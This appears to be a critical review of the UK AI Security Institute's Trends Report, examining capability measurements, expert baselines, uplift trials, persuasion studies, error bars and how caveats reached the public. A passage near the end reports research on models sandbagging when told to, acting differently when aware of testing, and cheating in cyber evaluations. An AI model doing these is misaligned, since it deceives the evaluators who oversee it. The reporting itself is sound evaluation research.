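METR's own caveats give some reason to expect a gap in level. On a small set of METR's internal programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the same job can count as ten hours for a newcomer and less than two for an insider. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff need, this could explain much of the gap. Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than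 the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company cannot settle the matter, but if the difference persists, trends from tidy tasks will be a poor guide to how fast AI changes real work.

### How far behind are open models?

In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that open models lag behind closed ones by four to eight months. The two figures come from the same method applied to different data.

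AISI measured the lag of open models by counting the months between the release of each leading closed model and the release of the first open model to equal or beat its score. It found a lag of about four months using the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. Using METR's 50% time horizons instead, it found a lag of eight months.

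AISI offered two possible explanations for the difference. Developers behind the frontier may try harder to do well on popular benchmarks like those in the index, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Open models may also be worse at long tasks in particular. AISI didn't test either explanation, and both could be true.

The data may also have played a part. METR doesn't test every model, so it could have missed the first open model to match a closed one, which would make the lag look longer than it was. AISI did describe the eight months as an upper bound. But the estimate could also be too low if AISI left out the closed models that no open model had yet matched by the third quarter of 2025, because those lags were still growing.

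The Trends Report's summary states that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, but its detailed section states that the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and that its estimated size after that depended on the test.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated the lag from the institute's own cyber tests. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

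The upper figure in AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro doesn't fit the estimate on this test, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber tasks. AISI treated its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it had only a few, but the larger lag on them is consistent with its earlier suggestion that open models struggle with long tasks.

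In earlier internal tests, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is four to seven months. AISI used its own cyber tests both times, so this fall is better evidence of a narrowing gap than a comparison with the Trends Report would be. But the new estimate depends on two open models, and one strong release can change it.

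A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because the difference also depends on how fast models are improving. A model five months behind the leader can handle tasks about two-thirds as long if the time horizon doubles every eight months, but only about half as long if it doubles every 4.7 months.

AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, open models would match them between August and November. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those two jumps. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, whose developer was about to release it for download, and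 found that it was still significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

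## Comparisons with human experts, and trials with people

AISI mostly relied on estimates to compare models with people on cyber tasks, but in chemistry and biology it had people answer the same questions as the models. The scores can be compared directly, but they don't show whether AI helps anyone do the work. To find that out, researchers have to give AI to some people and withhold it from others. Trials of this kind have produced more mixed results than the tests.

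### What "60% better than experts" means

The AI Security Institute uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

In the Trends Report's summary, AISI wrote that models now exceed this baseline "by up to 60%". This means the best model's score was 60% higher than the experts' 38%, not 60 percentage points higher, so it scored about 61%. In 2022 models scored about 40% below the experts, or about 23%. The rise over three years is large, but the best model still lost more than a third of the marks.

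| Test | Experts' score | When a model first beat the experts | Best model compared with experts | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | First quarter of 2024 | Up to 60% higher | About 61% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 | Shown only on a chart | Shown only on a chart |
| Troubleshooting questions | 44% (biology), 38% (chemistry) | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% higher (biology) | About 83% (biology) |
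| Questions with images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Second quarter of 2025, on two tasks | Shown only on a chart | Shown only on a chart |

A relative score depends heavily on how hard the test was. If experts score 38%, a perfect model is 163% better. On the image task where experts scored 64%, a perfect model would be only 56% better, so it would look less impressive than the biology model, which scored 61%. AISI had both scores, so it could have avoided this problem by giving the difference in percentage points.

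The result also depends on whom AISI chose as experts. AISI counted people as equivalent to PhD holders if they had, for example, at least four years of experience in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a lot about dangerous research but little about laboratory technique. If a panel of specialists answering only questions in their own fields had scored 55%, the same model would have scored 11% higher than the experts instead of 60% higher. AISI also compared the best model so far with the experts as a group, so the result doesn't show that the model would beat the best expert.

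The way people are paid can also lower the human score. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that when AISI paid a fixed rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some people typed a short wrong answer to questions that looked too hard and moved on. This makes the experts seem less able than they are, and the models better by comparison. AISI partly avoided the problem by working with people it already knew. For large experiments, it also asked colleagues to look for ways to earn the money without doing the work.

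The Trends Report does not say whether these experts had web access and up to an hour per question, as experts did in AISI's 2024 tests. According to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, AISI tries prompts and tools on a separate set of questions, then tests each model with the combination that works best. This is a reasonable way to find out what a skilled user could get from a model, but the experts had no comparable preparation.

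### Letting AI mark the answers

Answers usually run to 100 to 400 words, so AISI can't mark them against a one-word key. Experts write guidance on what a correct, partly correct or incorrect answer contains, and another language model uses it to mark the answers. AISI's sample instructions describe every answer as the work of a scientist, so the marking model isn't told whether a person or a model wrote it, though it may be able to infer this from the style. The Trends Report does not explain how partly correct answers count, so 61% may be a share of the available marks rather than of the questions.

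AISI has human experts mark a smaller number of answers and compares the results. It typically does this with 50 answers from each question set when a model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. On the usual measure of agreement, 1 means two markers always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported values of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets. They found no evidence that markers favoured their own answers.

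A marker that is too lenient with everyone understates the models' lead over the experts. If it accepted one in ten wrong answers, the experts' score would rise from 38% to 44% and the model's from 61% to 65%, so the model's relative lead would fall from 60% to 47%. A marker that favours the way models write would exaggerate their lead. For instance, marking guidance that lists points to mention may reward thoroughness, and a model can cover every point with much less effort than a chemist.

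AISI researchers Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Skewed Score* that AI markers have "shown mixed reliability" and may have biases that vary with the subject, the type of answer and the scoring method. They proposed a statistical model that estimates these biases alongside the main result, such as which of two AI systems did better. The Trends Report cites this line of work in a caption but doesn't report how closely AI and human markers agree for its own scores.

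### Protocols, troubleshooting and images

Laboratory work takes more than answering short questions, so AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An AI marker scores each protocol from 0 to 10. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component and would fail without correction. Models first reached 5 in late 2024, and AISI checked some of their protocols in a real laboratory to see whether the scores were realistic.

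In *Long-Form Tasks* (December 2024), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explained this method with a harmless example, a plan for genetically modifying petunias. The marker works up the scale one level at a time and stops at the first level whose requirements the protocol doesn't meet. It marks every protocol ten times, and AISI takes the median. 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview were rated feasible, compared with 61% for the second-best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

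Human experts checked a small sample of the plans that had passed and lowered the scores of more than 70%. The AI marker had often accepted plans that left out a detail the scoring guide required. A lower score did not necessarily put a plan below 5, and Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether the missing detail mattered in practice. But an error this large could easily change when models seem to cross the threshold. AISI may have improved the marking in the following year, but the Trends Report does not give a new rate of agreement with experts.

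The Trends Report also claims more than its detailed results show. A list of milestones near the beginning includes models outperforming PhD-level experts at writing protocols, and a chart beside it has a line for the expert baseline, but the section on protocols gives only the feasibility threshold and no expert score. Pencharz and colleagues had written a year earlier that an expert baseline would make the results easier to interpret.

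A model first beat the experts on AISI's written questions about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong, in mid-2024. By late 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested could do so. The best scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. This lead is more convincing than the one on general biology questions, because the experts lost about three times as many marks as the model. AISI's summary describes the model as up to 90% better at "providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments", but the test consisted of written questions, and nobody had to carry out the advice.

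Models took longer to match experts when the questions included photographs, such as a picture of a dish or an instrument reading that a beginner might send. Until shortly before the report, their advice was far worse than that of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. In the second quarter of 2025, a model beat the experts for the first time, on two of the three tasks. AISI thought this could give many more people access to advice critical to laboratory work.

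Models were weaker at designing plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. In AISI's tests, they became good at finding the necessary information in online databases but still struggled to produce a complete design. AISI nevertheless wrote that the work "might now be streamlined from weeks to days". That may be true for a specialist who can finish the design, but a beginner would still have to do the part that the models couldn't.

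### What 4.7 times the odds means

Officials admitted in the 2023 discussion paper that studies had not yet compared AI with web search. Without that comparison, an alarming answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that AI helped, since the user might have found the same information on a website. An uplift study makes the comparison by giving one group AI and the internet, and another only the internet. Pencharz and colleagues called such studies the gold standard for measuring how much AI helps, but said they are slow and expensive.

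In one such study, AISI had people without a scientific background write protocols for recovering a virus. Those with frontier AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.175, which is a success rate of 54% (1.175 ÷ 2.175). Misreading the result as 4.7 times the success rate would give 94%.

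AISI did not publish either group's success rate, so readers can't work out how much AI helped. The table shows what the result would mean for different success rates without AI.

| Success rate with internet only | With AI (4.7 times the odds) | Range from the confidence interval | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 |
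| 80% | 95% | 92–97% | 1.2 |

A government would draw different conclusions from the first and last rows. In the first, most people fail even with AI, but four times as many succeed with it as without it. In the last, the internet already gives most people what they need, and AI adds little.

Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* misreads the result, saying that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That would be roughly right only if very few people succeeded without AI. The article also says that AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory, but AISI described laboratory checks only for some of the model-written protocols, as a test of its scoring guide. It did not report that anyone had tried out the non-experts' protocols.

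### From the page to the laboratory

Carrying out instructions is very different from writing them, and AISI has published very little about whether AI helps people do it. In the Trends Report, AISI wrote that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It didn't give success rates, the number of participants or results for a group without AI. The link between use and success is also weak evidence that the model helped, because determined people may both ask more questions and work harder.

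AISI had run several uplift studies by December 2024, and it said in the Trends Report that it hoped to publish more of its laboratory results. Its list of posts still includes no report on them.

The best public evidence comes from a trial by the American research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without a teacher or written protocols. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally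 block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was whether people completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

If AI had improved the odds of completing these tasks as much as it improved the odds of writing a protocol in AISI's study, about 25% of the AI group would have succeeded, or 19 people instead of 4. Even the upper end of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to a success rate of only about 17%. The people, tasks and models differed between the two studies, so the results don't contradict each other. But a government shouldn't assume that an improvement in written plans carries over to practical work.

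The trial was too small to rule out a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The AI group did better on other measures. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis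 after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Test scores had suggested a much larger effect. A researcher who worked on the trial recalls in a METR post (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3 and still mostly failed. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. On one task, the models often gave incorrect information. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but requested the right ones no more often.

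Manual skills may also be hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Among those with AI, 40% never uploaded an image, so they didn't get the kind of help that AISI's photograph questions test. But people who uploaded more images or used AI more did no better at growing cells, which differs from what AISI saw in its internal studies. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

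The trial ended in August 2025, so it included none of the models released since. It also did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. A group with newer models, better training in using them or some laboratory experience might gain more.

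AISI has extended the method to cyber security. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned on how much AI helps less-skilled attackers. In the trial, 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI's own cyber scores can't be used to measure this help because they cover what models do by themselves.

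### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly than laboratory skill, because the outcome is a change in someone's stated opinion. For a study published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI had people discuss political issues with a range of language models. It recorded their views before and after the conversation and compared the change with that in a control group.

Larger models changed people's minds more, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than increasing its size. With this training, a small open model could rival a much larger and more expensive one. A company's control over its best model therefore offers limited protection, because a campaign could download a smaller model and train it to persuade.

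The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but it also made the models' claims less accurate. AISI concluded that the factors that make models more persuasive, including size, tend to make them less accurate. Its own chart only partly supports this. Among the open models that AISI had trained in the same way, the larger ones were more accurate. Companies' own models varied widely in accuracy, and some were no more accurate than much smaller models. Since companies train their models differently, size may not be the cause of these differences.

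The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, people can close the chat, and they also hear from friends, opponents and newspapers. The Trends Report gives no figures for how long the changes lasted.

The 2025 study compared models with one another. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and reported that it was more persuasive than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 percentage points. AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), or about 12.8 points in total.

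The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to act. When it asked for donations to charity, AI raised giving by 16.6 to 26.0 points compared with a control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than stated opinions, because people can say they agree with a chatbot without giving anything up.

Participants rated their conversation partner on seven ways of encouraging people to give, such as stirring emotions or explaining what a donation would achieve. They rated AI higher on all seven. These ratings may not explain why AI raised more money, since people who have just donated may give higher ratings to whoever persuaded them.

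As with the biology questions, the result depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. All the conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* took place in writing, whereas canvassers usually persuade people by talking to them. In writing, they can't use tone of voice or facial expression, and a system that can produce relevant facts in seconds has an advantage. The comparison is fair for online messaging but less informative about doorstep conversations. Nineteen people from one firm are also a small sample of the profession.

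### Voters and emotional support

A chatbot that can persuade people when told to won't necessarily mislead those who only want information. AISI used a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters and two randomised trials to investigate whether chatbots mislead people seeking information. In the survey, 32% of chatbot users reported using one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which AISI estimated was equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The two figures are consistent if about 41% of eligible voters used chatbots. Both depend on people correctly remembering what they did and when.

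AISI then compared people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more accurate statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. This is the kind of comparison with web search that was missing in 2023, though it covers politics rather than dangerous science. AISI cautioned that other studies had reached different conclusions.

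The voter study's result is consistent with the persuasion experiments because they tested different situations. In the persuasion experiments, AISI tested how far a model could move people's opinions, and some of its methods for doing so made the model less accurate. In the voter study, people used a chatbot to find information. That study is reassuring about ordinary use in 2024 and 2025, but it can't show what would happen if someone deployed a chatbot to win votes.

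AISI surveyed 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK census, about their emotional use of AI. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, but only 8% did so every week and 4% (about 80 people) every day. The category is broad enough that it could include both someone who once asked a chatbot for advice after an argument and someone who talks to an AI companion every night. The Trends Report's summary gives the 33% as "over a third of UK citizens". The survey's margin of error is about two points either way, so the true share could be over a third or as low as 31%.

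AISI also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters. The forum normally had about 33 posts an hour. During one outage this rose more than thirtyfold, to roughly 1,000 in the busiest hour, and many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The posts show that some users were distressed but not how common this was. Even if a different person had written each post in that hour, they would have made up 0.04% of the forum's 2.5 million members. A surge of posts is also normal when a popular service stops working.

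A randomised trial could show whether using AI for support makes people more dependent on it or whether people who already feel lonely use it more. AISI mentioned it had run large trials on the effects of human-AI interaction, but this part of the Trends Report includes only the survey and the forum data.

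## How the Trends Report presents its numbers and caveats

The Trends Report puts most of its warnings about these results in its introduction and appendix, which many readers will skip. Their conclusions depend more on how AISI drew the charts and which warnings it included in the summary and press release.

### A line that can only rise

Most of the AI Security Institute's capability charts have a stepped line showing the best score any tested model had reached by each date. In this invented example, five models take the same test.

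| Model | Released | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 20% | 20% |
| B | July 2023 | 35% | 35% |
| C | January 2024 | 28% | 35% |
| D | July 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| E | January 2025 | 44% | 50% |

The line climbs from 20% to 35% and then to 50%, where it stays. Two of the five models, C and E, scored lower than the model before them, but the line doesn't show these drops because it plots the highest score so far, set first by B and then by D.

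This is mostly reasonable for a report about security, because an attacker would choose the best model available, and a weak new release doesn't remove the stronger old one. But the line also wouldn't fall if a company withdrew a model.

The line can also rise through luck. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 50%, and chance typically moves a measured score about 3 points up or down. The line will rise from an average of 50% for the first model to almost 55% for the best of the ten, even though the models haven't improved. Luck on this scale can't explain the rise from under 9% to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks, but it is a good reason to ignore a small step at the end of a line.

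A model can set a genuine record overall and still do worse than earlier models on particular tasks. In July 2026, AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

AISI presented its cyber range results differently, on a chart with a row for every model. In the PDF edition, it headed this chart with the remark that performance "remains patchy", which would be hard to guess from a line showing only the best result so far.

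### What outsiders cannot check

AISI did not label any model or company in its own results. It said it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not compare particular models or developers. It also withheld the details of high-risk tasks, and its methods for them, to prevent misuse.

The case for withholding tasks is stronger than the case for withholding model names. A detailed test of whether a model can help recover a virus might itself help someone do it, and published questions can end up in training data. Naming models carries neither risk, though it might strain relations with the companies that give AISI early access. AISI did not offer this as a reason for withholding the names. It had already named models in its 2024 pre-release reports, and in July 2026 it compared named open and closed models on cyber tasks.

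Without model names, outsiders can't compare AISI's score for a model with the developer's own or repeat a public test on the same model. They also can't tell whether one model leads in several fields, or whether a step in a trend line came from a better model or from a company that AISI hadn't tested before. The charts include release dates, so a well-informed reader could guess some names but couldn't confirm them.

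*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard published four months before the Trends Report, lists 28 things that a report on chemical and biological tests should include. The list was written for reports on a single model, so AISI never set out to satisfy it. For its chemistry and biology questions, AISI gives several of the items: the approximate number of questions, the number of attempts, error bars and the experts' scores. It leaves out the exact version of each model, an example question with an answer, and the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability.

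McCaslin and colleagues accepted that some details are too dangerous to publish. Testers can black out parts of an example question, or show the details to an independent body that then vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an AI safety or security institute for this role. This works for a company, but AISI can't independently check tests that it wrote and ran itself. Another country's institute could, and AISI already runs joint tests with its American counterpart. The Trends Report contains no such statement from an outside body.

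### Old dates for new versions

As with cyber time horizons, AISI dated each model by its first release even when it had tested a later version, and acknowledged that this may understate the pace of improvement. It can also make a milestone appear earlier than it happened. Suppose a company releases a model in March that can't beat the experts, then releases an update in September that can. If AISI tested the September version, its chart would show a model beating the experts in March.

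AISI tested later versions of some models released before 2025 but does not identify them. Its dates for when models first beat experts in biology, chemistry and troubleshooting are all in 2024, so any of them could be months too early. The charts may also make progress look slower than it was.

AISI warned in May 2026 that later versions of a model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates of the frontier. The warning came after a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the first on AISI's cyber ranges.

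### How AISI calculated its error bars

AISI's error bars show the standard error of the mean. To calculate it, AISI first works out a model's success rate on each task, usually from ten attempts, and then applies this formula:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the task success rates, which measures how much they vary, and n is the number of tasks.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks ten times each, and succeeds 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 times. Its average success rate is 50%, and the standard deviation is about 41 percentage points. Dividing that by the square root of the number of tasks gives a standard error of 13 points, so the error bar runs from 37% to 63%.

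With 40 tasks and the same spread, the bar would be half as wide. More attempts at the same ten tasks would barely narrow it, because nearly all of the spread comes from differences between tasks.

An error bar of one standard error on each side is much shorter than the 95% interval that many scientific papers use. Under ideal conditions, the shorter bar contains the true value about two-thirds of the time. For the ten tasks above, a 95% interval would run from roughly 21% to 79%.

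Intervals of this kind depend on the central limit theorem, a statistical result about averages of many independent measurements, and conditions are seldom ideal with so few tasks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked such intervals on simulated tests with a known success rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. AISI averages ten attempts per task, while most of the simulations had one, so the size of the shortfall may differ for AISI's intervals.

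The formula fails when a model gets everything wrong. Every task then has a success rate of zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the error bar has no width, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval. For a model that tries ten tasks once each and fails them all, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. No model had completed AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, so the formula gives all earlier models an error bar with no width.

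### What the error bars leave out

AISI's formula treats every task as independent. Suppose ten hacking tasks involve two programs, five for each, and a model can break into one program but not the other. It succeeds on five tasks and fails on five, so the formula gives a standard error of 17 percentage points. But the tasks cover only two programs, and treating the results as two observations, 100% and 0%, gives a standard error of 50 points.

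*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual correction for related tasks still tends to understate the uncertainty when the tasks come from only a few sources. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave reliable intervals for tests of every size. AISI did not report how closely its tasks were related, so outsiders can't tell by how much its error bars are too short. The self-replication score is an obvious case to check, because its 11 tasks fall into four groups.

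The error bars also leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks. AISI wrote that they capture uncertainty about a model's true average across different tasks. That description would be right if AISI had drawn its tasks at random from everything an attacker or a chemist might want to do. But people wrote or selected the tasks, and another team might have chosen harder ones, which would have lowered every model's score.

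The error bars also leave out marking errors and the effects of the scaffold and the token limit. AISI knew that such choices matter. In July 2025, it helped to lead an international exercise in testing agents, and its account of the exercise quotes a lesson from earlier rounds: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

However, the error bars can overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between two models. All the models are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually hard task lowers every model's score. If one model does slightly better than another on every task, it is very probably the better model, even if their error bars overlap. A task-by-task comparison would show this, but AISI did not publish the scores for each task. It only advised readers not to make too much of small differences.

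AISI had more suitable methods available. In May 2025, according to the list of posts on its website, AISI introduced HiBayES, a tool for statistical models that account for how tasks and results are grouped. AISI may have preferred the simple formula for the Trends Report because it is easier to explain to the public.

By May 2026, AISI had changed its method for cyber time horizons. It randomly resampled its tasks and attempts 1,000 times, recalculated each model's horizon every time, and plotted the ranges that contained the middle 50% and 95% of the results. This is an improvement because readers can see how wide the uncertainty is for the newest models. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from this kind of resampling are also too narrow for small tests, and resampling can't make up for the lack of long tasks in AISI's collection.

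### Caveats that mostly point one way

The appendix to the Trends Report lists three main limitations. Results from controlled tests may not carry over to the real world, where cost and delays also matter. The results are a snapshot and may not include very recent models. AISI may also have underestimated what models can do, because it often couldn't train them further, did not give them as much computing power as possible and did not always build special scaffolds.

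AISI's later research supports the third of these, at least for cyber tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reported that larger token budgets raised success rates. In July, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, compared with its usual 2.5 million. But on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, no model improved beyond its usual budget. AISI suggested that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

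A model can also score low for reasons unrelated to ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined records of 6,390 test runs and found some in which the model refused the task or had trouble with its tools. Such a run may count as a failure even if the model had the skill. The Trends Report does not give the number of these failures, so readers can't tell how much they lowered the scores.

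A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for cases where a model had planned to underperform without being told to. The monitor found none, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that the monitor could have missed some sandbagging.

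AISI wrote much less about errors that make scores too high than about errors that make them too low. The appendix doesn't mention leaked questions, lenient AI markers or cheating, although AISI says in a chart caption that it is still working on how to check its AI markers. Seven months later, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The warning about controlled tests covers a different problem, which is that even a correct score may not carry over to the real world. Someone who reads only the appendix would conclude that models are probably more capable than the charts suggest. That may well be true for cyber tasks, but AISI did not establish it for every field.

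### Which caveats reached the public

The government published a press release and a factsheet on the same day as the report, and AISI published a post with five key findings. The table shows whether four of the report's main caveats appear in each.

| Document | A snapshot in time | Not a forecast | Controlled tests, not real use | May underestimate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, introduction and appendix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
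| Trends Report, executive summary | No | No | No | No |
| AISI's post on five key findings | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Press release | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Factsheet | No | No | No | No |

The press release has a paragraph on what the report does not show, while the executive summary has nothing similar. The AI Security Institute wrote in its post that the trends "are not guaranteed to continue", but did not state that the results are not a forecast.

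The government's press release is also more precise about software than AISI's executive summary. In the summary, AISI wrote that the best systems could complete tasks that would take an expert over an hour, but didn't mention how often they succeed. The press release gives the rate, more than 40%, and so does the list of milestones that follows the summary. In the PDF, AISI wrote in the chart's heading that models can now "frequently" complete such tasks, but the rate printed beside it is 42%, so the models failed more often than they succeeded.

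According to another heading in the PDF, models do cyber tasks "as well as technical non-experts". This may be right, but the comparison is based on AISI's difficulty levels, which it set by the experience a person would need. The chart has no scores from people.

The list of milestones also makes progress in cyber security look greater than it was. AISI wrote there that models had gone from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. The list defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience, instead of the one to three years in the glossary, which makes the models' starting level look lower and their improvement larger.

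The milestone also doesn't show how rarely models succeeded. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, and the claim about expert-level tasks in 2025 required only one success. Officials then introduced an error in the press release, which says the expert-level task needs "up to 10 years of experience", while the report says such tasks typically need more than ten.

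Near the top of its executive summary, the Trends Report states that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". This refers to the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate. Success rates themselves can't keep doubling, because they can't exceed 100%. Readers unfamiliar with this measure could easily think that AI becomes twice as good at everything every eight months.

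The UK government's press release goes furthest beyond the evidence when it says that AI was helping non-experts with laboratory work they could not have managed before. To support that claim, AISI would need to show that similar people without AI had failed, but AISI's brief account of its novice studies includes no such comparison.

Officials also wrote that no models in AISI's tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI itself said only that it had found no evidence that models sandbagged or copied themselves without being told to, and that its monitors might have missed some sandbagging. AISI also measured a 40-fold difference between two systems in the time experts needed to get past their safeguards in one area of misuse. The press release calls this a 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

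The UK government's factsheet has no test results, and so no exaggerated numbers, but it promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier systems can and cannot do. AISI's tests can show that a model is able to do something, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might change the result, as AISI itself warned.

### From disagreement to measurement

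In the 2023 papers, officials mainly warned that experts disagreed, for example about when AI might match people's general abilities or whether people could lose control of it. They also mentioned problems with test scores, but had no test results of their own that needed caveats. Most of the caveats in the Trends Report are about measurement.

Caveats about measurement are progress from the earlier caveats about disagreement between experts, which officials could do little about except describe, because researchers can investigate a measurement problem. In December 2025, AISI warned that it might have given models too little computing power. By July 2026 it had measured how much this mattered, and it now tests models with several amounts of computing power.

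But the Trends Report says less about how far experts agree on what the results mean. It says that many experts take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously, but leaves out those who consider it very unlikely, whom officials had mentioned in 2023. Experts could also accept AISI's biology scores but disagree about whether the capabilities they measure make an attack more likely. McCaslin and colleagues ask testers to report notable disagreements of this kind, but AISI reported none. AISI had interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from automating most mental work and published the main points in autumn 2025, but the Trends Report does not cite them.

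## How the papers were received and used

Most people who heard of either set of papers did so through a speech, a news story or a minister's statement. Journalists reported the findings and governments used them to justify decisions, but neither the coverage nor the government use shows that the evidence was sound. Far fewer people tried to assess the evidence. A House of Lords committee made one of the more thorough attempts and published its conclusions three months after the Bletchley summit.

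### The speech and the headlines

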